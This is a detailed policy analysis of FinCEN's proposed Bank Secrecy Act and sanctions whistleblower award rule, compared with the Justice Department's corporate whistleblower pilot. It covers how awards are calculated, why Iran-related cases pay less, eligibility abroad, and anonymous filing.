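The range applies to the combined award for all whistleblowers in a case. If two people supplied the evidence that won a $20 million case, they would share between $2 million and $6 million, and FinCEN would decide how to split it.

FinCEN proposes a more generous rule for smaller cases. When 30 percent of the amount collected is $15 million or less, which means the government collected no more than $50 million, FinCEN would presume that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent. If OFAC collected $20 million from the machine-tool exporter, the clerk's presumed award would be $6 million.

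| Penalties collected | Total award |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Nothing, because the penalties must exceed $1 million |
| $1.5 million | $450,000, by presumption |
| $20 million | $6 million, by presumption |
| $50 million | $15 million, by presumption |
| $51 million | $5.1 million to $15.3 million |
| $150 million | $15 million to $45 million |

The presumption creates an odd drop in the award a whistleblower can count on once penalties exceed $50 million. A whistleblower in a $50 million case could expect $15 million, but in a $51 million case FinCEN could lawfully pay $5.1 million. Penalties would have to reach $150 million before the guaranteed minimum was $15 million. FinCEN could avoid this drop by paying close to 30 percent in cases slightly above $50 million, but the proposal doesn't require it to. FinCEN could also remove the drop by applying the presumption to the first $50 million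 of every case.

FinCEN could depart from the presumption if paying the maximum would undermine the program's integrity or objectives, for example because the whistleblower had sabotaged the company's compliance system. It expects to use this exception rarely.

In larger cases, FinCEN would choose a percentage by considering seven factors, none of which has a fixed weight. Three come from the statute: how significant the information was, how much the whistleblower and their lawyer helped, and how far an award would serve the government's interest in deterring violations. FinCEN would add the whistleblower's own part in the wrongdoing, any unreasonable delay in reporting, their use or abuse of the company's internal reporting system, and the conclusions of other agencies.

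A participant in the scheme can still earn an award unless a court convicts them of a related crime. But when calculating the award, FinCEN would exclude the whistleblower's own penalties and any penalty a company pays mainly because of conduct the whistleblower directed, planned, initiated or controlled. An export manager who designed the Dubai scheme and then reported it would gain little from the exporter's fine.

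FinCEN would compare the parties, allegations and transactions in small Treasury and Justice Department cases to decide whether to combine them into one covered action. The cases would not have to end on the same day. Three combined penalties of $500,000 each would produce a presumptive award of $450,000. Combining cases would be at FinCEN's discretion, so a whistleblower could not count on it.

### Counting only what the government collects

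The amount in a press release can be much larger than the amount FinCEN would use to calculate the award. If the exporter agreed to pay $20 million in installments and went bankrupt after paying $8 million, the clerk's maximum award would be $2.4 million. FinCEN could pay the clerk as installments arrive, or pay earlier if it reasonably expected the rest of the money, but it would not have to.

Agencies sometimes credit one another's penalties so that a company does not pay twice for the same conduct. In FinCEN's example, FinCEN imposes a $100 million penalty, the Justice Department imposes $50 million, and FinCEN credits that $50 million toward its own penalty. The penalties total $150 million, but the government collects only $100 million, so the maximum award is $30 million rather than $45 million.

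Forfeited property, restitution and other payments to victims do not count, and neither would property that OFAC has blocked. FinCEN reasons that the owner of blocked property has neither agreed nor been ordered to pay it, but this exclusion appears only in FinCEN's explanation of the rule, not in the rule's text. The statute defines the penalties that count as money "ordered to be paid." FinCEN would also count money that a company agreed to pay, which would help whistleblowers by removing a possible argument against awards in settled cases.

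### Why Iran cases would pay less

One exclusion could sharply reduce awards for tips about Iran. In 2015 Congress created the US Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund, which compensates Americans harmed by terrorism that certain foreign states, most importantly Iran, have supported. Under 34 U.S.C. § 20144, the fund receives all the criminal penalties and 75 percent of the civil penalties for sanctions violations that involve doing business with such a state. FinCEN would treat this money as victim compensation and leave it out of the award calculation.

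Suppose OFAC collects a $40 million civil penalty from a company that sold equipment to Iran. Of that, $30 million goes to the victims' fund, and the award is a share of the other $10 million. At 30 percent, the whistleblower gets $3 million. In an identical case involving Russia, the award would be $12 million. The award in a civil Iran case therefore ranges from 2.5 to 7.5 percent of the announced penalty.

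The exclusion would also make it harder to qualify for any award, because FinCEN applies it to the definition of penalties, which determines whether a case passes the $1 million threshold. A civil penalty for dealing with Iran would have to exceed $4 million for more than $1 million to count. A criminal fine for the same conduct, however large, might not count at all. A whistleblower could then get an award only if the case also produced penalties that did not go to the victims' fund.

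These reductions affect an area where FinCEN is looking for tips. On November 23, it reported about $14.7 billion in potentially Iran-linked financial activity between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Newsroom America. Networks in the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and Singapore featured prominently. An employee in one of those places who reads FinCEN's Iran bulletin and expects 30 percent of an announced penalty could receive much less.

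A tip about an American bank's general failure to monitor suspicious payments might earn a larger award than one about a direct sale to Iran, because less of the penalty may have to go to the victims' fund. The whistleblower could not be sure of this in advance. FinCEN notes that officials may not decide how much of a penalty the fund should receive until after they announce the case, which could also delay the notice and the award.

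FinCEN's reading is open to challenge. The statute excludes "any victim compensation payment," but a company that pays OFAC a fine is not compensating victims. A whistleblower could argue that the payment remains a fine wherever the government later sends the money. FinCEN relies on another part of the United States Code, which keeps victims' money out of the fund that pays awards. That provision clearly limits which money can finance an award, but whether it also limits the award's size is less clear, since FinCEN could pay the whistleblower with money from other cases.

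### How the award fund works

Under the United States Code, the Financial Integrity Fund can receive a new penalty only if its balance is $300 million or less when the government collects the penalty. If the fund held $290 million and Treasury collected a $100 million penalty, the balance could rise to $390 million. New penalties would then go elsewhere until awards brought the balance back to $300 million or less. CBO, describing the House version of the bill, instead said the fund could hold up to $300 million. Treasury can invest money the fund does not immediately need in government securities, and the fund keeps the income even when its balance is above $300 million.

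The $300 million figure does not cap an individual award either. If the fund falls short, Treasury must make up the difference from the penalties in the covered action behind the award. Those penalties may not be enough when most of the money comes from a related action by another agency. For example, if OFAC collects $2 million and BIS collects $40 million after the same tip, the presumptive award is $12.6 million. If the fund were empty, Treasury could use only the $2 million from OFAC's case to pay it.

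Under the proposed rule, the whistleblower would have to wait for the remaining $10.6 million until the fund had money again, and FinCEN would decide which whistleblowers to pay first. The fund is unlikely to be empty while Treasury is collecting large penalties, but the order of payment could matter if several large awards came due at the same time.

Most federal criminal fines go to the Crime Victims Fund, and the statute bars any money due to that fund from entering the Financial Integrity Fund. FinCEN proposes to exclude the terrorism victims' money from the award calculation, but not these fines. A $10 million criminal fine for evading Russian sanctions could therefore increase an award by $3 million, but that $3 million would have to come from other penalties.

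### The Bank of America penalties as an example

On October 13, 2026, Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for violating anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws. FinCEN imposed $1.2 billion but credited a $750 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks. OFAC reached a separate $11.66 million settlement. These amounts come from *A Treasury Enforcement Action Echoes the Administration’s Anti-Corruption Priorities*, a post by TRACE International, an anti-bribery business association.

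TRACE International does not mention a whistleblower in its account of the case and gives no evidence connecting the penalties to a tip. A whistleblower may still have been involved, since officials have to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential. The hypothetical below assumes that one eligible person's information led to all the penalties and that the bank paid in full.

The credit reduced the combined amount the bank owed FinCEN and the OCC from $1.95 billion to $1.2 billion. FinCEN's share was $450 million. Adding OFAC's $11.66 million gives $461.66 million without the OCC's share and $1,211.66 million with it.

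| Penalties counted | Total | Award at 10 percent | Award at 30 percent | Share of a $300 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN and OFAC only | $461.66 million | $46.2 million | $138.5 million | 15 to 46 percent |
| FinCEN, OFAC and OCC | $1,211.66 million | $121.2 million | $363.5 million | 40 to 121 percent |

Counting the OCC money would raise the minimum award by $75 million and the maximum by $225 million. The OCC is part of Treasury, but its case would be a covered action only if it also included a claim under a covered statute, and bank regulators usually impose penalties under banking law. The whistleblower's safest argument would be that the OCC's case was a related action, which would require evidence that the OCC had acted on the same tip.

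The whistleblower could also argue that the $750 million counts because FinCEN credited it toward its $1.2 billion order. FinCEN defines penalties as collected when someone has deposited the money and the government has credited it "in satisfaction of any order," which seems to cover the $750 million. But in FinCEN's example of a credit, both penalties come from agencies whose cases can be covered actions, so it's unclear whether money paid to a bank regulator would count. With $225 million potentially at stake in one case, FinCEN should resolve this in the final rule.

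At the top of the range, the award would exceed the fund's $300 million cutoff by more than $60 million. FinCEN could still pay it, because Treasury could cover the shortfall from the $461.66 million the bank would have paid in the two covered actions. At the bottom of the range, a fund with $300 million could pay the award and keep more than half its balance.

A tip that led only to the OFAC settlement would earn far less. Thirty percent of $11.66 million is about $3.5 million, and the award could be lower because some of the settlement might go to the terrorism victims' fund. According to TRACE International, the apparent violations involved sanctions on Iran as well as Russia, Belarus, Burma, Somalia and global terrorism. But if FinCEN decided that its own case and OFAC's arose from substantially the same facts, it could treat them as one covered action and calculate the award from both.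 The same tip could then earn at least $46 million. Combining cases helps small ones reach $1 million, but it could change awards much more in large cases.

### Objections to the proposal

FinCEN asked for public comment on several of these choices, including who should be ineligible, how it should set awards, and whether $15 million is the right limit for the presumption. The strongest objections concern the 120-day wait, how much discretion FinCEN would keep, and the effect of large awards on companies' compliance systems.

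Congress did not put a waiting period in the statute, even though it extended awards to people who report violations as part of their jobs. Compliance officers are among those most likely to understand a sanctions scheme while it is happening. During a 120-day wait, a smuggling network can move its money, close its front companies and ship much more equipment.

FinCEN intends the wait to give companies that invest in good compliance programs a chance to use them. A company could investigate, fix the problem and decide whether to report itself, since self-reporting often brings a lower penalty. FinCEN also worries that without a wait, staff might undermine those programs to earn an award. It considers 120 days long enough to serve these purposes while limiting the harm from late tips.

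That reasoning is persuasive when the company is honest, but much less so when senior managers are running the scheme. FinCEN asked whether people in these roles should still be eligible when they reasonably believe disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial injury to the financial system or national security, or that the company is about to obstruct an investigation. The proposed rule contains neither exception. Adding both would deal with the worst cases and still give honest companies their 120 days.

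Businesses have the opposite concern, that compliance staff will bypass them. A compliance officer could earn millions by letting the company miss its chance and filing on day 121, but may earn nothing extra for stopping a violation early. Besides requiring the wait, FinCEN would consider whether the whistleblower used the internal system or damaged it. In cases that qualify for the presumption, though, the award would already be at the maximum, so using the internal system could not increase it. The main incentive to report internally would then be to secure an earlier date for the tip.

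FinCEN would have discretion over nearly every step. It would decide whether a case deserves a notice, whether to combine cases, whether the tip led to the result, what percentage to pay and whom to pay first if money ran short. Whistleblowers could challenge some of these decisions in court, but not an award amount within the legal range. In a case that brought in $400 million, that range would be $40 million to $120 million.

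FinCEN argues that it needs this freedom because the facts of each case differ, and the statute leaves the amount to its discretion. The 30 percent presumption removes much of the uncertainty for cases up to $50 million, and FinCEN expects it to encourage tips and save staff time. Above that level, a potential whistleblower would know the minimum award but have little basis for predicting the actual amount. FinCEN plans to publish its award decisions periodically, without identifying whistleblowers, so later applicants, unlike the first ones, would have some precedents.

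## The Justice Department's pilot and its awards from forfeited money

The Justice Department's pilot pays whistleblowers from forfeited property, which FinCEN would exclude when calculating its awards. The whistleblower can receive a share of what remains after costs, but no share of any fine. If a smuggler forfeits $50 million in equipment and pays a $500,000 fine, FinCEN could not pay the whistleblower anything. The Justice Department could pay up to $15 million, less a share of its costs, if the smuggler was a company that violated sanctions.

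The Justice Department's fact sheet *Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024) describes the pilot as modeled on the programs at FinCEN, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. The department created the pilot to gather tips about corporate misconduct that those programs do not cover.

### When sanctions joined the list

The full guidance, the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), took effect on August 1, 2024, and listed four subject areas:

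- crimes by financial institutions and their insiders, including money laundering and breaches of anti-money-laundering rules
- foreign corruption involving companies
- bribes and kickbacks that companies pay to American public officials
- health-care crimes, mainly those against private insurers, patients and investors

These categories do not include sanctions or export controls. A bank employee's report that the bank had laundered money for a sanctioned customer might have fit the first category, but a clerk's report that an American exporter's machine tools were going to a sanctioned Russian factory would not have fit any of them.

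That changed on May 12, 2025, when Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, issued the memorandum *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime* (2025). It added six kinds of corporate crime, effective immediately:

- sanctions offenses
- material support of terrorism
- crimes related to cartels and transnational criminal organizations
- trade, tariff and customs fraud
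- immigration violations
- procurement fraud

The department also removed the wording that had limited health-care tips mostly to private insurance, according to the law firm Foley's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)* (2025). A July 2026 revision did not change the subject areas.

The additions do not apply to earlier tips, because under the 2024 guidance the department judges each claim by the policies in force on the day the whistleblower submitted the tip. If the clerk had reported the Russian shipments in January 2025, the sanctions category would not have existed yet.

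Export-control offenses are still not on the list. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* page, updated on October 6, 2026, names sanctions but not export controls. A whistleblower might argue that a company commits "trade fraud" when it lies about where a shipment is going. Galeotti's memorandum does not define the term, but its only example is tariff evasion, which concerns goods entering the country. A whistleblower who relied on this argument could damage their career and still not qualify for an award.

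A money-laundering charge might not bring an export case into the pilot either. The guidance and the memorandum mention money laundering in connection with financial institutions, foreign corruption and cartels. The charges in the Florida chip case were ECRA violations, smuggling and money laundering. None clearly fits the list unless a bank or a sanctioned buyer was involved.

### How much the pilot can pay

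The department must forfeit more than $1 million in net proceeds before it can pay anything. It can then award up to 30 percent of the first $100 million and up to 5 percent of the next $400 million. Amounts above $500 million add nothing. If F is the net forfeiture in millions of dollars and A is the total award:

A ≤ 0.30 × F, when F is between 1 and 100

A ≤ 30 + 0.05 × (F − 100), when F is between 100 and 500

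A ≤ 50, when F is above 500

If $250 million in forfeited money remains after costs, the first $100 million allows an award of up to $30 million and the other $150 million can add as much as $7.5 million, for a maximum of $37.5 million. Awards in a single case cannot total more than $50 million, even if several people share them.

The table compares the pilot's awards with what FinCEN would pay under its proposed rule. The two programs base their awards on different money, so one case would rarely produce the same amount under both.

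| Amount that counts | DOJ pilot, from net forfeiture | FinCEN program, from penalties collected |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0 to $3 million | $3 million, by presumption |
| $50 million | $0 to $15 million | $15 million, by presumption |
| $100 million | $0 to $30 million | $10 million to $30 million |
| $250 million | $0 to $37.5 million | $25 million to $75 million |
| $500 million | $0 to $50 million | $50 million to $150 million |
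| $1 billion | $0 to $50 million | $100 million to $300 million |

At $500 million, the pilot's maximum award equals FinCEN's minimum award. Above that amount, FinCEN's minimum is higher.

The pilot also has a presumption, but a weaker one. If the department decides that an award is appropriate and finds no reason to reduce it, it presumes that the whistleblower should get the full 30 percent of the first $10 million, or $3 million. The presumption doesn't apply to anything above $10 million.

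The net proceeds can also be much smaller than the headline figure. The department first subtracts the costs of the forfeiture, certain investigation costs and any transfers that the law requires. Owners and lenders with a valid claim to the property come before the whistleblower, as do individual victims, whom the department must compensate as fully as the law allows. If the victims of an investment fraud lost more than the government recovered, the whistleblower could get nothing. The whistleblower does come before victims that are companies or government agencies.

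Sanctions cases often have no individual victims with losses to repay, which leaves more forfeited money to count toward an award. Iran cases may again be an exception. If the law requires forfeited money from such a case to go to the terrorism victims' fund, the department would have to subtract that transfer before calculating an award.

Many large corporate cases involve little or no forfeiture. Seagate's $300 million payment, for example, was a civil penalty. A tip that led only to a civil penalty would earn no award from the pilot, even if the tip concerned sanctions.

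### An award nobody can demand

The legal basis for the pilot is 28 U.S.C. § 524(c), which allows but does not require the attorney general to pay for information that leads to a forfeiture. The department could therefore start the pilot without new legislation, but it could not give whistleblowers the right to payment that section 5323 gives them.

The Justice Department describes its guidance as an internal memorandum that creates no enforceable rights. The guidance leaves both the award and its size to the department's "sole discretion" and rules out appeals and judicial review. Even if the clerk met every condition, testified at trial and helped prosecutors find $20 million in hidden accounts, the department could pay nothing, and the clerk could not challenge that decision in court. Under the FinCEN program, the clerk could challenge a refusal in a federal court of appeals, and a successful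 claim would bring at least 10 percent.

The department says it intends to use its discretion to pay more for important information, for extensive help (such as identifying assets to seize) and for using the company's internal reporting system. It would pay less to someone who delayed reporting without good reason or interfered with that system. It could refuse to pay an executive who oversaw the people involved and ignored warning signs.

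Someone who "meaningfully participated" in the crime cannot get an award, but the department can make an exception for a person with a minimal role. For example, a clerk who changed one invoice on a manager's orders might still qualify. FinCEN's proposal is more generous to participants because it would exclude only those convicted of a related crime.

Whistleblowers' lawyers objected to the department's discretion over awards from the start. The National Law Review's *The DOJ’s New Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program* (2024), which also appears on the website of a law firm that represents whistleblowers, called discretionary awards part of a corporate "wish list" that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had long promoted. These lawyers are not neutral, since they earn more when awards are larger and more certain, and only Congress could have guaranteed a minimum award. But they are right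 that discretion weakens the incentive to report. A potential whistleblower who might lose a job must discount a possible $3 million by the chance that officials will refuse to pay, and the pilot has no published decisions from which to estimate that chance.

The lack of a dedicated statute also weakens protection from retaliation. Congress can let a fired employee sue for lost pay, but the department cannot create that right in a memorandum. If a company punishes a whistleblower, prosecutors may refuse it credit for cooperating and may bring an enforcement action where the law allows one, but neither step restores the whistleblower's job.

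Section 5323's ban on retaliation may still protect someone who reports sanctions or Bank Secrecy Act violations to the Justice Department, but an employee who reports a company's immigration violations would have to rely on another law.

The pilot's three years run out at the end of July 2027. The department can extend the program, change it or let it lapse without a vote in Congress. It has said that if the pilot ends, it will still consider tips received during the pilot, under the rules in force when each tip arrived. This matters because a sanctions investigation can easily take longer than three years. But by its own terms, the memorandum containing this promise creates no enforceable rights, so a whistleblower would have to rely on the department's later leaders to keep the promise.

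The same flexibility has also helped whistleblowers. The department added sanctions offenses in a single day and changed an important eligibility rule in July 2026. FinCEN has a much stronger statute but has gone almost six years without a final rule.

### Tips that FinCEN could also reward

For most of the pilot, the rule on other award programs made the sanctions category much less useful than it looked. The 2024 guidance excluded anyone who "would be eligible" for an award from another federal program if they reported the same scheme there. This exclusion applied even if the person had not applied to the other program or that program was not paying anyone.

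Suppose the machine-tool exporter pleads guilty to violating sanctions, pays a $5 million fine and forfeits $40 million. FinCEN's presumed award would be $1.5 million, based on the fine alone. The pilot's maximum would be $12 million, assuming no deductions. Under the old rule, the clerk's eligibility for the FinCEN award would have ruled out an award from the pilot, even though FinCEN is not yet paying awards.

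The clerk could have been better off if the exporter had paid a fine of $500,000 instead of $5 million, because the case would then have fallen below FinCEN's threshold. On a plain reading of the guidance, the clerk would have had no other award to claim and could have sought the $12 million. The sanctions category the department added in 2025 was therefore useful mainly in cases with large forfeitures and small fines. The rule created the same problem for tips about banks' anti-money-laundering failures, which both programs had covered since the pilot began.

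The department loosened the rule on July 30, 2026. It now excludes only people who receive an award from another program for reporting the same or substantially the same misconduct, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Loosens the Whistleblower Program's Bar on "Other Program" Claimants*. The clerk could file with both FinCEN and the Justice Department and remain eligible for the pilot.

The clerk still could not count on two full awards. Under another change that Sidley describes, the department may reduce or refuse an award if the whistleblower has received, or may receive, one from another program. It will consider whether the tip led to separate or overlapping enforcement actions, and whether a second award would duplicate the first. The clerk could argue that the awards are not duplicates, because FinCEN would pay a share of the fine and the pilot a share of the forfeiture, but the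 department could answer that both sums come from one prosecution.

The order of payment could also matter, because the clerk could lose the chance of a much larger award from the pilot if FinCEN paid the $1.5 million first. Before accepting a small FinCEN award, a whistleblower in a case with a large forfeiture should find out what the Justice Department intends to do.

People who filed before July 30, 2026, may still fall under the old rule, because the 2024 guidance applies the policies in force on the day of the tip. Filing the same facts again would probably not help, since the department would already have them. The department could solve this by applying the new rule to pending claims, and it has good reason to, because the old rule hurts the people who reported sanctions evasion soonest after May 2025.

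### The company's 120 days

When an employee reports a crime internally, the Justice Department will generally decline to prosecute the company if it meets the conditions of the Criminal Division's policy on corporate self-disclosure. The company must report the crime to the department within 120 days of receiving the employee's report. It must also cooperate fully, identify the people responsible, repair the harm and give up its illegal profits, according to Foley.

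The company keeps this chance even if the employee has already gone to the government, but it must come forward before the department contacts it, according to the Justice Department's program page. Suppose the clerk tells the exporter's compliance office about the Russian shipments on March 1 and files with the Justice Department on March 2. The exporter has until June 29 to report the violations, but it loses that chance if a prosecutor calls in April and it has not yet come forward.

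A company cannot know when that call will come, so the safest course is to confess quickly. A. Tysen Duva, head of the Criminal Division, told compliance professionals in May 2026 that companies should disclose misconduct before they finish investigating it, according to Sidley's *Don't Wait*.

The clerk also has 120 days from the internal report to file with the department. If the clerk meets that deadline and the exporter passes on the clerk's information, the department will credit the clerk with it and treat March 1 as the date of the tip. A clerk who left everything to the company and filed on June 30, a day late, could lose that credit.

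A whistleblower could also lose an award if the company confesses. The pilot pays only from forfeited money, and the guidance requires a prosecution, a corporate criminal settlement or a civil forfeiture case. A company that avoids prosecution may give up its profits through forfeiture or through a separate process called disgorgement. The 2024 guidance doesn't say that disgorgement counts. If it doesn't, a whistleblower could report promptly, help the company expose the scheme and still get nothing because the company disgorged its profits instead of forfeiting them. The department could fix this by confirming that money from companies it declines to prosecute will count.

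Compliance officers and internal auditors usually have to wait 120 days after alerting the company before they can earn an award. The pilot waives the wait if they reasonably believe that reporting is necessary to prevent a crime likely to harm national security, or that the company is about to obstruct an investigation. FinCEN's proposal has a similar wait but neither exception. A compliance officer who discovered that the exporter was about to ship military equipment to Russia might be able to go to the Justice Department at once and remain eligible for the pilot, but would have to wait to file with FinCEN.

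### Many tips and no announced awards

The pilot had brought in about 250 tips by early December 2024, according to the law firm Bradley's *250 Whistleblower Tips*. In September 2025, Galeotti said the department had received another 313 in the four months since it widened the program and had found 120 of them worth investigating further, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright reported. Some of those concerned sanctions evasion, but Galeotti did not say how many, and the investigations may not lead to forfeitures.

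A later Justice Department notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed eCollection eComments Requested; New Collection* (2026), reports higher figures, with 30 to 60 submissions in a usual week and "well over 1,000 unique submissions" by December 12, 2025. Galeotti's 313 tips average about 18 a week, so the notice's weekly rate may include repeat submissions and follow-ups, or tips may have risen sharply in late 2025.

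By any of these counts, the pilot receives far more tips than FinCEN does. The comparison is weak evidence of whether discretionary awards work as well as guaranteed ones, because the pilot covers many more kinds of crime.

The department has not announced any award under the pilot. On October 6, 2026, more than two years after the pilot began, its program page listed none and said that the forms for claiming one would be "available soon". The lack of awards is unsurprising, since investigators have to build a case, a court usually has to order the forfeiture, and the money has to reach the department's forfeiture fund. The missing forms are harder to excuse, because whistleblowers need one to claim an award and have only 90 days to do so after the department publishes a successful forfeiture.

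Two other Justice Department programs are easy to confuse with the pilot. The Antitrust Division awarded a whistleblower $1 million in January 2026 under its own program for antitrust crimes that affect the Postal Service, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Is Serious About New Criminal Whistleblower Programs Involving Fraud and Antitrust*. The National Fraud Enforcement Division has a program that pays for fraud tips as soon as prosecutors bring charges. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) page does not list sanctions evasion as a subject, so someone who reports it cannot use that program to get paid sooner.

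## Paying and protecting whistleblowers outside the United States

Separate rules govern award eligibility, anonymity and job protection, and whistleblowers abroad are much better served by the rules on eligibility than by the other two. FinCEN could pay a whistleblower in Singapore or Dubai even if US law does not protect that person from being fired. It could also promise to keep the person's name confidential and later give it to a defendant or a foreign police force.

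### Who abroad can earn an award

Under the proposed rule, an individual of any nationality could be a whistleblower. FinCEN would exclude companies, trusts and other legal entities. A Singapore trading firm that reported a competitor could not claim an award, nor could a London research group that traces the owners of front companies, but their employees could file in their own names. If several people filed together, each would have to submit a separate form.

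FinCEN would also exclude foreign officials acting in the normal course of their job duties. The exclusion covers members, officers, employees and contractors of foreign governments and their subdivisions, departments and agencies, and of foreign financial regulators and law enforcement bodies.

Suppose a customs officer in Malaysia opens a container and finds servers addressed to a company on OFAC's main sanctions list. FinCEN would refuse the officer an award because the officer works for a foreign government and found the servers on duty. Resigning before filing would not help, because the exclusion also applies to people who held the job when they learned the information. An officer who instead heard about the shipment off duty, from a cousin at a freight company, could probably qualify.

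A clerk at a private reseller in Singapore who processed the order for those servers would be eligible because the clerk does not work for any government. If the reseller also supplied computers to a Singapore ministry, it would be a government contractor, but the clerk would still be only a contractor's employee.

Eligibility is less clear for an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company. The SEC's equivalent rule excludes employees of an "instrumentality" of a foreign government, a word that US courts in foreign-bribery cases have applied to companies that a government controls and uses for a public purpose. FinCEN reviewed the SEC's rules when it designed its own, but its definition omits the word, so the engineer has a good argument for being eligible.

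FinCEN has not explained the omission, though, and could still decide that a particular company is in effect an agency of the Chinese government. Its reason for excluding officials would also apply to employees of some state-owned companies, since paying someone at a state arms maker could anger Beijing as much as paying a ministry official. FinCEN could settle this with one sentence in the final rule.

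That reason is diplomatic. FinCEN worries that awards to foreign officials would make the United States appear to interfere with other countries' sovereignty. Governments might then cooperate less under treaties, including those that let prosecutors request evidence from abroad. The concern is serious because many countries could treat a payment to a customs officer for information gathered at work as a bribe. But by excluding foreign officials, FinCEN gives up its main incentive for port inspectors, company registrars and central bank staff, who see evidence that few private employees can. They can still send tips, but they would not receive an award.

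FinCEN acknowledges that Congress did not put this exclusion in the statute. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, submitted *AML Whistleblower Act Rulemaking Comments* (2026) with a law firm that represents whistleblowers. The comments argue that FinCEN has no power to disqualify people whom Congress left eligible. The center thinks FinCEN could still use such factors to reduce an award.

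Winning that argument might not help the customs officer, because the statute itself excludes employees of law enforcement agencies who were acting in the normal course of their duties, and FinCEN's version of that provision is not limited to American agencies. An official at a foreign trade ministry would have more to gain from winning it.

The exclusion may also be easy to get around. The customs officer could tell a friend about the container, and the friend could file a tip. The proposed tip form includes a question about whether the information came from a foreign official, but the rule would not disqualify the friend for that reason. FinCEN plans to exclude people who get their information from someone who obtained it through a crime or from privileged legal communications. It could also exclude people who get their information from foreign officials, or accept that some of the officials'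 information will arrive through other people.

The DOJ pilot also pays foreign nationals but has its own eligibility rules. A public employee abroad should check those rules before filing, because FinCEN's exception for information learned off duty may not apply.

### Reports that start somewhere else

People abroad often take their information first to someone other than Treasury, such as a newspaper, an anti-corruption group, the local police or a US embassy, and often do so without an American lawyer, according to the National Whistleblower Center. Reporting to an embassy would not set the tip's date, because embassies belong to the State Department and receipt by its staff would not count. If a clerk reported to the US embassy in Singapore in March and to FinCEN in September, the tip would be dated September.

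A tip would also not count as voluntary if "any agency or authority" had already asked the whistleblower about the matter, and read literally, that could include the Singapore police. FinCEN probably means only American bodies, because it defines an "appropriate agency or authority" as a federal or state one, and the tip form covers only inquiries from American bodies. FinCEN should make this clear in the final rule, since local police may well question a reseller's staff before any US agency does.

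The National Whistleblower Center's *First Supplement AML Whistleblower Act Rulemaking Comments* (2026) proposes giving whistleblowers 90 days to file a FinCEN form after an earlier report. FinCEN's proposal requires only that they file within a "reasonable time." The SEC allows 30 days, which the center considers too short for people whose local lawyers do not know the American rules. The center also wants FinCEN to excuse late forms from people who otherwise qualify, as the SEC has done in some cases. A fixed deadline with a waiver would serve foreign whistleblowers better than an undefined one, because they are the least likely to hear about later guidance.

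### Sending money to a sanctioned country

FinCEN does not propose to exclude whistleblowers because they live in Iran, North Korea or Russia, but paying them could be difficult. Many sanctions programs allow the US government's official business, which may cover Treasury's side of the payment, but the money also has to pass through banks. A US bank generally cannot send money to a sanctioned bank or to an account in Iran unless a regulation allows the transfer or OFAC licenses it.

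Whether an award needs a license would therefore depend on the whistleblower, the bank and the sanctions program. An unsanctioned Russian accountant with a bank account in Kazakhstan might not need a license. The same accountant could not simply ask for a transfer to VTB, a large Russian bank under US sanctions. If the whistleblower were personally on OFAC's main list, a US bank would normally have to freeze the award.

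The proposed rule contains no general license for awards. OFAC and FinCEN could arrange one together and have good reason to do so before the first award, because FinCEN is already asking for tips in Farsi.

### The Iran bulletin

The request in Farsi is one of seven translations of FinCEN's September 2026 bulletin, *Blow the Whistle on Iran-Related Illicit Finance*. When it released the English version, FinCEN (2026) asked for information about violations of the Bank Secrecy Act and OFAC's sanctions, including those involving Iran's proxies and facilitators in other countries. It also warned that Treasury was prepared to act against any foreign company supporting illicit Iranian commerce. An accountant at a trading company in Dubai or a shipping agent in Istanbul could have the information FinCEN requested.

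*US Treasury urges global whistleblowers to expose Iran’s ‘financial lifelines’* (Hilotin, 2026), published in the Dubai newspaper Gulf News, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that people with useful information could be eligible for a reward regardless of where they live or who employs them. FinCEN's proposal is narrower than that. It would allow awards regardless of where people live, but some employees would be excluded because of who they work for. For example, an official at a foreign central bank who learned of Iranian payments at work would get nothing.

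The bulletin may also mislead private employees, because much of Treasury's campaign against Iran does not produce penalties. Treasury mainly puts companies and banks under sanctions. Hilotin cites 36 Iran-related sanctions on September 8, aimed at airlines, aviation companies and intermediaries, and an action against VTB on September 14. A sanctioned company does not pay a fine, and FinCEN would not count its frozen property as a penalty. A tip that led only to sanctions of this kind would therefore earn no award, however much it damaged Iran's finances.

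A tip earns an award only if it leads to a penalty case, and Treasury can bring one against a foreign company only if the company broke US law. If the Dubai company buys Iranian oil and pays in dollars through a New York bank while hiding the oil's origin, it causes the bank to violate sanctions, and OFAC can fine the company. If it pays in dirhams through a local bank and the deal has no US connection, there may be no violation, although Treasury could still put the company under sanctions. The accountant should therefore look for dollar payments, American goods or American customers before counting on an award. Even a successful case could pay less than expected, because part of an Iran penalty may go to the terrorism victims' fund.

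### Filing without giving a name

A whistleblower could send FinCEN a tip anonymously from anywhere, but the proposal is inconsistent about whether anonymous filing requires a lawyer. The rule text allows it "through an attorney," while FinCEN's explanation and the form's instructions make the lawyer optional. FinCEN probably intends the lawyer to be optional, and it should correct the rule text to match.

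The choice matters more abroad, where a lawyer who knows the American program may be hard to find and a local lawyer may be afraid to take the case. But a person who files alone and leaves no contact details cannot answer investigators' questions, and whistleblowers must provide further information on request to remain eligible for an award. FinCEN suggests including an email address or telephone number.

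A lawyer would become compulsory if the whistleblower also wanted to apply for the award anonymously. The application would work as follows:

1. The whistleblower fills in the award application, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks the whistleblower's passport or other government identification, which must be valid and unexpired.
3. The lawyer files a second version of the application, which leaves out the whistleblower's name and carries only the lawyer's signature.
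4. The lawyer keeps the original. If FinCEN asks for it before paying the award, the lawyer must hand it over, and FinCEN verifies the whistleblower's identity.

FinCEN would therefore learn the whistleblower's name before paying an award. Anonymity would protect the whistleblower during the investigation, when a leak could do the most damage. After that, the whistleblower would have to rely on FinCEN to keep the name confidential.

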